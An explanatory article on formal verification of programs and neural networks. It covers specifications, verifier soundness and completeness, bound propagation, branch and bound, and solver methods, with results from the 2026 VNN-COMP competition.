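# Formal verification of neural networks, verification of software, and programs that are correct by construction

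## What does it mean to verify a program or a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a program, a chip or a trained neural network, does what a written specification requires. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Turing proved a small fact about each instruction, then combined these facts into a proof about the whole routine. A year earlier, he had described "unorganized machines", a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. For most of the time since, researchers who verified programs had almost no contact with those who trained neural networks.

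### A small program and its specification

Verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. It usually has two parts. The precondition states what the proof may assume before the program runs, and the postcondition states what must hold when it has finished. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, illustrates both with a program that computes the absolute value of a number:

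```
r := i
if i < 0 then r := -i
```

Suppose the precondition is that i is an integer, and the postcondition is that r ≥ 0. Verifying the program means showing that *every* integer i gives an r that is not negative. If i ≥ 0, the second line does nothing, and r stays equal to i. If i < 0, the second line sets r to −i, which is positive. This proof covers infinitely many inputs because we reason about the program's text instead of running it.

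A counterexample is a concrete input on which the property fails. Vojdani found one by comparing the proven program with the same absolute value function in Java, whose ordinary integers occupy 32 bits and run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Given the lowest of these, Java returns the same negative number, because the correct answer, 2,147,483,648, is one more than the maximum. The proof was about mathematical integers, which have no maximum. To fix the specification, either the precondition can exclude that input or the postcondition can allow its negative result.

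The postcondition r ≥ 0 is also too weak because the one-line program `r := 0` satisfies it, so a verifier accepts that program. Adding the requirement that r equal either i or −i rules it out. Similarly, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order. In the extreme case, *SpecRL* (2026) notes, a precondition that is never true or a postcondition that is always true admits any behaviour.

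*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and as complete if it produces one or the other for every question of its kind in a finite time. A verifier that ignores the test `i < 0` and tracks only ranges, for example, is sound but incomplete. For i between −10 and 10, both i and −i lie between −10 and 10, so it can conclude only that r does too. It returns "unknown", although the property holds. Incompleteness is inconvenient, but unsoundness is far worse, because a property reported as proven may be false. The scoring in the field's annual contest reflects this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown"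 and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one.

### Why tests cannot show that no failure exists

A test runs the program on one input and checks the result. A failed test provides a valuable counterexample, but a passed test, taken alone, establishes something only about that input. Vojdani's thousand test inputs happened to include the one bad input. A thousand inputs drawn uniformly from the 2³² possible values would have had about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of including it.

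Testing a function on every possible input amounts to a proof if the number of inputs is finite, an exception that *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses. At a billion tests a second, testing the absolute-value function on every 32-bit input takes about four seconds, but testing a function of two such inputs would take about 585 years. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did the same calculation for his university's machine, which multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at 2¹⁴ a second, running each of them once would take 30,000 years. He concluded that anyone who treats a mechanism as a black box can only test it, and that confidence about the untested cases has to come from its internal structure.

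A program made of highly reliable modules can still be unreliable. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, works through a point of Dijkstra's: if each of a thousand modules is correct with probability 99.9%, and their errors are independent, the whole program is correct with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The number of possible inputs is much larger for images. A standard test picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, it can take at least 26 of the usual 256 grey levels, so a single picture has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ possible variants.

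### A neural network as a function and as a program

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the values it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and replaces every negative result by zero. This last operation, max(0, z), has the name ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. With x for the input and L for the number of layers:

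- h₀ = x
- hₖ = max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), for k = 1 to L − 1
- f(x) = W_L h_{L−1} + b_L

Each W is a table of numbers called weights, and each b is a list of numbers called biases. The last layer usually omits the ReLU because its outputs are scores, which may be negative. A network that classifies images outputs one score for each label, and its answer is normally the label with the highest score.

The absolute-value function can itself be written in this form, using two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and their sum, f(x) = h₁ + h₂. For x = −3, the neurons give 0 and 3, which add up to 3. This is a program made of two assignments and a sum, with no loop and no memory kept from one input to the next. Albarghouthi treats networks in general this way, as programs whose steps can be listed in advance. Even a recurrent network, which applies the same layer again for each word of a sentence,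 can be unrolled into such a list once the length of the sentence is known. Verifying a network therefore doesn't require reasoning about loops that may run any number of times, as verifying ordinary software does, though it has other difficulties.

The instructions in this little program show almost nothing about what it does, because every network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output has the same instructions. Its four weights and three biases make this one compute the absolute value. In practice, nobody writes those numbers. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to reduce the error on a set of examples, and it might well end with a final bias of −0.02 instead of 0. The network then returns −0.02 at x = 0, and the postcondition r ≥ 0 fails for every x between −0.02 and 0.02, even though no line of the code is faulty.

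The absolute value at least has a definition to check against. Most networks exist because their task has none. Albarghouthi calls full functional correctness, in Turing's sense of a program that computes exactly a given mathematical function, an unrealistic goal for deep learning: nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. What people can write down are particular properties. The most studied is local robustness, which requires that the classification of one given input stay the same under every change up to a stated size. For an image c and a network f, it reads:

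- precondition: every pixel of x differs from the same pixel of c by at most 0.1
- postcondition: f gives x the same label as c

This property does not depend on the correct label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if the network is wrong about c, the proof guarantees only that it stays wrong for every nearby image. A person has to look at c to check whether the network classifies it correctly.

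Other properties come from the application. For a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions, one specification requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 when an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and moving much more slowly than the aircraft. The network recommends the action with the lowest score. Someone who understands air traffic had to come up with this specification, and Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

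### Three activities that share a name

"Verification" covers work that begins from quite different places.

| Activity | Starting point | What the proof establishes | Who writes the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a property of a trained network | A network with fixed weights | One chosen property, usually over a bounded set of inputs | Researchers or experts in the application, separately from training |
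| Proving a finished program (post-hoc verification) | Existing code | The code meets its specification on every input that the precondition allows | Engineers, who must state what the existing code ought to do |
| Developing program and proof together (correctness by construction) | A specification and no code | Each step of development preserves correctness, so the finished program meets the specification | The developers, before the code exists |

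Each neural network verification problem is narrow. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, an instance consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit, and whoever proposes the benchmark supplies the specification. A benchmark might contain one digit classifier and a hundred images, which makes a hundred separate problems, because a proof for one image proves nothing about the others. The specification file defines what counts as a counterexample, and the tool either finds one or shows that none can exist.

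For conventional programs, the specification can cover much more, including everything the program is supposed to compute, but someone still has to write it. Meyer says that writing formal requirements is as hard as programming, and that this is the main reason only a minority of projects verify their code.

Dijkstra argued for the third activity in *The Humble Programmer* (1972). He wrote that proving a program after writing it only adds to the programmer's burden, and advised programmers to "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand" by first asking what a convincing proof would look like and then constructing a program that fits it. Meyer writes that in practice nobody gets both the specification and the code right in one attempt, so people specify a little, implement a little, try the proof, and correct whichever side turns out to be wrong. This blurs the line between the last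 two rows of the table, but they still differ in how free the developer is when a proof fails. A developer who has not yet settled the code can choose a structure that is easier to prove, while an engineer with a million lines in service has much less freedom to do so. A trained network has no lines of code to rewrite, so the usual recourse is to train it again.

### Statistical guarantees and explanations

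Even without a formal proof, measured accuracy supports a statistical claim. A network that labels 99% of a random sample correctly will probably do about as well on further inputs from the same source. This claim is about typical inputs, while a proof covers the worst case. A neural network can be very accurate on typical inputs and still fail in the worst case because, as Brau and colleagues explain, the tiny changes that flip its answer are easy to compute deliberately but rarely occur by chance.

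Randomized smoothing is a cleverer kind of statistical guarantee, and people easily mistake it for verification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify an image x, g considers many copies of x with random noise added, and returns the label that f gives most often. Let p be a lower limit, above one half, on the probability that f gives this leading label to a noisy copy. Then g's answer cannot change under any alteration of x smaller than

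R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Size here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R comes to about 1.16. For scale, a length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 grey levels out of 255.

The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute p for a large network. Cohen and colleagues instead estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is wrong. Greater certainty requires more samples. Even when all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is limited to about four times σ.

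Unlike a formal proof, this guarantee covers only g, the voting procedure, and not f deployed alone, and it can be wrong because of an unlucky sample. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a rate of false certificates below 0.1% rules smoothing out where security demands certainty. That seems too strong as a general verdict, since few engineering guarantees are that reliable, but at the permitted rate a million certificates could include about a thousand false ones. The advantage of smoothing is that it treats f as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes it as scaling to larger models and datasets than verification does.

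Interpretability is the study of how a network arrives at its answers, whereas the properties in this section constrain only its output for a given input. A verifier may use every weight in a network to prove that it still classifies a handwritten 7 as a 7 after small changes to the image, without showing the user which strokes the network relies on. A persuasive explanation of those strokes, in turn, does not guarantee anything about the network's output on the next image.

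### What every proof takes for granted

A proof is certain, in Meyer's phrase, "within the limits of the theory and the tools". The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean: the software that checks it, the mathematical model of the machine, the specification, and any code that the proof leaves out. The Java counterexample came from the model of the machine. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a similar and famous error in binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. The program had been proved correct and tested in a textbook, but two decades later it was found to fail on lists of about a billion items, because the sum of two positions exceeded the largest 32-bit integer. Neural networks have a similar problem. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the networks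 run in rounded floating-point arithmetic, so a result very close to the boundary of a property can depend on the machine that computes it.

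## How does a neural network verifier prove a property?

If the arithmetic is exact and the specification is right, a verifier only has to determine whether every input x in a set X gives an output f(x) in a set Y.

for all x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y

X comes from the precondition and Y from the postcondition. Local robustness fits this form. For an image x₀ to which the network gives the label c, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, define it in a way that amounts to this:

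- X contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε
- Y requires f(x)_c − f(x)_i > 0 for every other label i

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel, so X is a box that extends ε to either side of x₀ along every dimension. The difference f(x)_c − f(x)_i is the margin by which label c beats label i. Since this margin is a weighted sum of scores, a verifier can add it to the network as one more layer and minimise it over X. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats verification in general as a minimisation of this kind, where the property holds if the smallest value is above zero.

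The property is false if any input in X produces an output outside Y, so a proof must cover all of the infinitely many inputs in X.

### Looking for a counterexample

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show how this works:

- x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The largest possible value of y is 2. The network reaches it whenever x₁ = 1, because the two sums are then 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂, neither of which is negative. So the claim y ≤ 1.5 is false, while y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2.5 are true.

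Many tools try to refute a claim before they try to prove it. For example, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that Ladner and colleagues describe among the entrants of the 2026 competition, begins with projected gradient descent. This method starts from a point in X, finds the small change to the input that would push the output fastest towards a violation, and takes a step in that direction. If the step lands outside X, the method returns to X, and then it repeats the process.

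Suppose the search starts at (0.2, 0.1). Both sums are positive there, so y = 2x₁ = 0.4, and raising x₁ raises y. The search climbs to (1, 0.1), where y = 2, which refutes y ≤ 1.5. If it starts at (−0.5, 0) instead, both sums equal −0.5 and y is 0. Small steps don't change y, so the search has no slope to follow and stays where it is. A failed search therefore doesn't prove the property. One of the competition's benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that gradient searches tend to miss, to catch verifiers that falsely report a proof.

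### Limits on the output

The simplest way to cover all of X at once is to compute guaranteed lower and upper limits for each layer from those of the layer before. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, we use the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. Here z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These interval bounds prove y ≤ 4 but neither of the two true claims above. They are loose because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to vary independently, whereas h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), so they are never both 2.

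Interval bounds are still useful, because they settle many ReLUs outright. Let l and u be the lower and upper limits on a neuron's sum z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it always returns 0. Only a neuron whose range extends to both sides of zero is unstable, as researchers call it, and for such a neuron the verifier can replace the bent line of the ReLU with three straight ones:

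- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they enclose a triangle, hence the name triangle relaxation. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. The triangle contains points that the real ReLU never produces. At z = 0 the ReLU returns 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to −ul/(u − l), which is 1 here. If z ranges only from −0.2 to 0.2, that maximum is 0.1. Shrinking X therefore makes the relaxation more accurate, which helps to explain why it is so much easier to prove a property for all small changes to an image than for all large ones.

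With every ReLU relaxed in this way, the problem is a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Standard solvers find the exact optimum, which is 3 for y. Wang and colleagues point out that these solvers need a lot of computation on large networks and are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors.

CROWN is a cheaper alternative, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. It keeps one straight line above each ReLU and one below, and substitutes them backwards from the output to the input:

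y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This proves y ≤ 3. Linear bounds are tighter than interval bounds here because x₂ enters z₁ with a plus sign and z₂ with a minus sign, so it cancels out. Interval bounds miss this cancellation because they treat z₁ and z₂ as separate ranges. However, linear bounds still cannot prove y ≤ 2.5, although it is true.

In a deeper network, the same substitution continues layer by layer. When the goal is an upper limit, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and a neuron with a negative coefficient its lower line. What remains at the end is a linear function a·x + c of the inputs, and its maximum over a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε has a closed formula:

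a·x₀ + c + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

In the example, a = (1, 0), c = 2, x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, which again gives 3. The lines depend on the limits l and u for each hidden neuron, so the verifier must compute those first, for example by treating each neuron in turn as the output. Zhang and colleagues obtained guaranteed limits for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They also gave suitable lines for smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

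Some tools, including CORA and PyRAT, instead work forwards with zonotopes, which are sets whose coordinates are all weighted sums of the same few unknowns. Because h₁ and h₂ share the unknown x₂, zonotopes also preserve the cancellation, and a standard zonotope gives the same limit of 3 on this network.

The line below an unstable ReLU can have any slope α between 0 and 1, because max(0, z) ≥ αz for every such α. Suppose x₁ is restricted to values between 0.5 and 1, and the claim is y ≥ 1. With α = 0 for both neurons, the verifier obtains only y ≥ 0. With α = 1, it obtains y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≥ 1, which proves the claim. Verifiers such as α-CROWN search for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope in the range gives a valid limit, so the result is sound even if the search stops early, though the limit may be looser. Better slopes don't help with the claim y ≤ 2.5 on the original box, because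 the calculation uses only the upper lines, and the triangle fixes the best straight line above each ReLU.

### Splitting the problem into cases

A ReLU is only difficult while its sum can have either sign. Branch and bound removes the difficulty by splitting the problem into one case where z ≥ 0 and another where z < 0. The verifier computes a limit for each case, and splits again wherever the limit is still too weak. For y ≤ 2.5 it proceeds as follows:

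| Case | Limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | undecided, so split on z₁ |
| z₁ < 0 | z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | proven |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | undecided, so split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | proven |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | proven |

The three proven cases cover every input, so y ≤ 2.5 holds. They also show that y never exceeds 2, its true maximum. The method can be complete because n unstable neurons have at most 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and the network is a linear function within each one. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of PyRAT claim that their tool is complete for ReLU networks.

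A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 gives three boxes, on which linear bounds limit y to about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, so this also proves y ≤ 2.5. Input splitting cannot prove y ≤ 2, however small the boxes become, because any box that contains the corner (1, 1) also contains points with z₂ on either side of zero, and the upper line then adds a little to the true value of 2. Splitting on signs avoids this error. Input splitting works best when there are few inputs. PyRAT, for example, uses it for small problems and splits on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

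Completeness also requires bounds that take the splits into account, which plain bound propagation does not do. In the narrower box, where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1, good slopes proved the claim y ≥ 1 without any splitting. If a verifier instead splits on the signs of both z₁ and z₂, one case is z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0, where the network computes y = x₁ + x₂. Plain bound propagation minimizes this over the whole box and gets −0.5, at (0.5, −1). But z₂ is 1.5 at that point, so the point is outside the case. The verifier therefore fails to prove the claim, even though it has no unstable neurons left to split.

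Wang and colleagues solved this problem with β-CROWN, which adds a multiple of the split condition to the bound. Because z₂ is negative in this case, adding βz₂ with β ≥ 0 can only lower the value, so

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂)

With β = 1, the right side becomes 2x₁, which is at least 1, so the case is proven. No input makes both sums negative, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ is at least 1, so the network's output of 0 in that case is not a real violation. The multipliers also show that the case is empty. Adding β(z₁ + z₂) gives a lower limit of at least β, which grows without end as β does, so the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete, whereas CROWN with splitting but without them is not, unless a slower solver checks for empty cases.

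Wang and colleagues found that β-CROWN was faster than an older method that solves a linear program for every case. They tested both on 100 robustness queries for one classifier of small colour photographs, using the same rule for choosing which neuron to split. The older method examined about 1,000 cases per query and took 2,368 seconds on average, while β-CROWN examined about 510,000 and took 226 seconds. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor, but the result suggests that examining many cases roughly can be better than examining a few precisely.

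Ren and colleagues reduce the number of cases for which a verifier must compute a bound. They noticed that the bound usually improves with each split, so a verifier can split on several neurons at once, check whether the resulting case is proven, and then search back for the point where the proof first succeeded. The bound does not always improve, because the verifier chooses new slopes after each split. On four of their five networks, the bound never got worse along at least 97% of the paths through the tree of cases, but on the fifth this was true of only 72%. Their method reduced average running time by 17% to 30%.

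### Giving the whole problem to a solver

Mixed-integer programming expresses the choice between the two sides of a ReLU as a variable d that must be either 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·d
- h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. If d = 0, the middle line forces h = 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A general-purpose optimiser can maximise y under them and return 2. In principle, it can settle any query of this kind. If d may take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation, so such optimisers typically start with that relaxation and then branch on d. Tighter limits l and u tighten the relaxation and reduce the branching needed.

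The α,β-CROWN verifier, which combines optimised slopes with split constraints, uses this formulation for smaller networks. Wang and colleagues also used it in part of an experiment on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. CROWN alone proved robustness for 16.0% of 1,000 images and took 0.7 seconds per image. Using mixed-integer programming to tighten some of the hidden layers' limits, then β-CROWN to split the remaining cases, raised the share to 69.9% but took 102 seconds per image. The maximum possible was 84.2%, because the network misclassified the other images or an attack found counterexamples for them. About 14% of the images remained undecided, so even a complete method can run out of time on a network of this size.

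*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) comes instead from work on SMT solvers, which are programs that decide automatically whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers and data. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints that repairs violated limits one at a time. Reluplex represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, z and h, and may temporarily violate h = max(0, z) while it searches.

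Suppose we ask Reluplex for a counterexample to y ≤ 1.5. One possible run, with the bookkeeping left out, goes like this:

1. Every variable starts at 0. Since y is too small, the solver raises it to 2 and raises h₁ to 2 to match.
2. Now h₁ = 2 but z₁ = 0, which violates the first ReLU, so the solver raises z₁ to 2.
3. The equation z₁ = x₁ + x₂ then requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, which makes z₂ = 0.
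4. All limits, equations and ReLUs hold. The solver returns (1, 1) as a counterexample, with y = 2.

This run proves the claim y ≤ 2.5 without splitting on any ReLU. The solver assumes the opposite, y > 2.5, and derives tighter limits from it. Since h₂ is at most 2, h₁ must exceed 0.5, so the first ReLU is active and h₁ = z₁. The same reasoning gives h₂ = z₂. Then y = 2x₁, which cannot exceed 2, and this contradicts the assumption, so the claim holds. Branch and bound needed two splits because its limits did not use the assumption that the claim was false.

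Reluplex has to split on harder queries. Katz and colleagues delayed each split until the solver had repaired the same ReLU five times. They found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for tighter limits to settle all the others. When a contradiction appears, the solver traces which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once. NeuralSAT, a current competition tool, builds on the same family of techniques.

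On the worked network, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Upper limit on y | Proves y ≤ 3 | Proves y ≤ 2.5 | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | no | no | no |
| Triangle relaxation with a linear solver | 3 | yes | no | no |
| CROWN, with or without optimised slopes | 3 | yes | no | no |
| Branch and bound with split constraints | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
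| Mixed-integer programming | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reluplex | answers yes or no to a given limit | yes | yes | yes |

### Why the worst case is hard

A network with 300 unstable neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good limits eliminate most of them in practice, but probably no method can do so for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

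The proof translates Boolean formulas into networks. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula true, and it is NP-complete even if each clause has only three terms. With two terms per clause, an example fits on one line:

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

No choice works, because each of the four possible choices makes one clause false. To turn the formula into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and write "not a" as 1 − a. A clause is true if its terms add up to at least 1. If s is that sum, max(0, 1 − s) is 0 for a true clause and 1 for a false one. One ReLU per clause is therefore enough, and the output

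y₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) − max(0, b − a) − max(0, a − b) − max(0, a + b − 1)

reaches 1 only if every clause is true. At each of the four corners, where a and b are 0 or 1, it equals 0.

A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, and some of these give the wrong result. At a = b = 0.5, all four ReLUs return 0 and y₁ = 1, as though the formula were true. A second output has to rule out such inputs. Two ReLUs per variable are enough, because max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere in between. Let y₂ be the sum of this expression and the same one for b. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. If a verifier proves that no such input exists, the formula has no solution.

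Katz and colleagues use a different construction to exclude values between 0 and 1, but as printed it accepts every input in that range. The theorem still holds because the two-ReLU version does exclude those values.

The SAT ReLU benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe applies this translation to random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Its proposer knows which 50 of the 100 formulas have a solution, so the benchmark can expose verifiers that give wrong answers. Its networks are hard to verify even though they have only one hidden layer. The number of inputs matters more than depth. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the plane along a line, so 300 neurons create at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of active and inactive neurons.

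No complete verifier can be fast on all ReLU networks unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, which most computer scientists doubt. A sound verifier that is always fast, such as CROWN, must therefore answer "unknown" on some queries. A counterexample to a property is short and easy to check, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every property that holds. A proof that records a branch-and-bound search may need to list an enormous number of cases.

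None of this determines how hard a typical query is. Ladner and colleagues report results for 60,000 robustness queries on image classifiers whose training was meant to make proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN settled all but 2,994. The share that timed out ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks.

Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool ReluSplitter makes benchmarks harder by rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, then max(0, z) equals z. The expression max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) + 2 also equals z, but the inputs to its two ReLUs can be positive or negative.

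## How large a network can be verified today?

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters (weights and biases). The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties in the benchmark for that network. On two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it settled only 123 of 200 queries. A parameter count therefore means little without knowing which property was checked and what share of queries the verifier settled.

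### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in the 2026 results, compared with the seven that Kaulen and colleagues ranked the year before. The organisers ran every tool themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Each team could choose a machine with more processor cores or one with a graphics processor. Ten of the 13 ran on a machine with a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, so these results come from fairly modest hardware.

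The 30 benchmarks contained 3,618 queries. Each query had a time limit of between 20 seconds and about an hour, and the limits within a benchmark normally had to total six hours or less. The main track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scored 100 and the others scored proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 queries counted as much as one with 1,080. The maximum total score was 2,400.

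α,β-CROWN won with 2,344, as it had in 2025. Vibecheck, a newcomer whose code an AI system wrote, came second with 2,279, ahead of PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The fifth tool, NNV, scored only 1,150.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 queries, or 94%. This figure makes the field look stronger than it is, because almost a third of the queries concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Many of the others are easy too. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, still settled 46% of the queries.

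### Aircraft advisories: from days to seconds

The best-known benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. The benchmark has ten properties, including the first section's requirement about a distant, slower intruder. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries.

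Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. PyRAT took one to three seconds on each of the first 45. Faster hardware must explain part of this improvement, but the tools have also become much better at splitting problems and computing bounds.

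These networks are tiny, but the properties are unusually meaningful because they cover wide ranges of flight situations, not just inputs close to a single example. The tools proved the property in 139 of the 186 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, so in a quarter of the cases the network violates its specification.

### Image classifiers

The competition's other benchmarks show how little the size of a network determines the outcome:

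| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | What may change | Time per query | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | wide ranges of flight situations | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | both inputs, from −2 to 2 | about 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | the camera's position or angle, very slightly | about 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
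| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | every pixel, slightly | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | every pixel, by one of five amounts | 8 min | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to all of them | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

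VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is large even by the standards of networks in practical use. Vibecheck proved 16 of the network's 18 benchmark properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. But some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. Each neuron in the first layer takes its input from a patch of three by three pixels, so one pixel influences 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons, and the rest don't change. Other properties let all 150,528 colour values change, but the benchmark's description doesn't state by how much. A score of 18 out of 18 therefore shows that verifiers can process a network of this size, but not that VGG-16 withstands changes that a person would notice.

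MetaRoom's high solve rate needs a similar qualification. Verifiers check whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves, and the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

The solve rates also depend on how the proposers chose their queries. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that CROWN could verify without splitting, so the best tool's 80% is its solve rate on the harder images. Selection matters even more for the benchmark that Ladner and colleagues draw from certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of its 60 queries, or 63%, though it had settled 95% of all 60,000 queries for the same six networks. The benchmark's proposer chose 18 of the 60 from the queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and another 18 from those that had taken it at least 100 seconds. In the competition,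 the time limit averaged six minutes.

Benchmark proposers also simplify networks to suit the tools, which makes the results look better than they would on the original networks. The object detector in one benchmark keeps the output format of YOLO, a standard system, but replaces most of the network with a much smaller one. Another benchmark replaces a database index's usual tree of small networks with one larger network, because the tools couldn't handle the step that chooses which small network to use.

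### What makes a network hard to verify

Unstable ReLUs are the main source of difficulty in the networks discussed so far, because each split can double the number of cases. The times on TinyImageNet, a benchmark with 200 photographs and a network of 3.6 million parameters, are consistent with this. Vibecheck settled 178 of the queries in less than 40 seconds each, but settled none of the other 22 within the limit of 100 seconds each. If each further level of splitting doubles the work, doubling the time limit allows only one more level.

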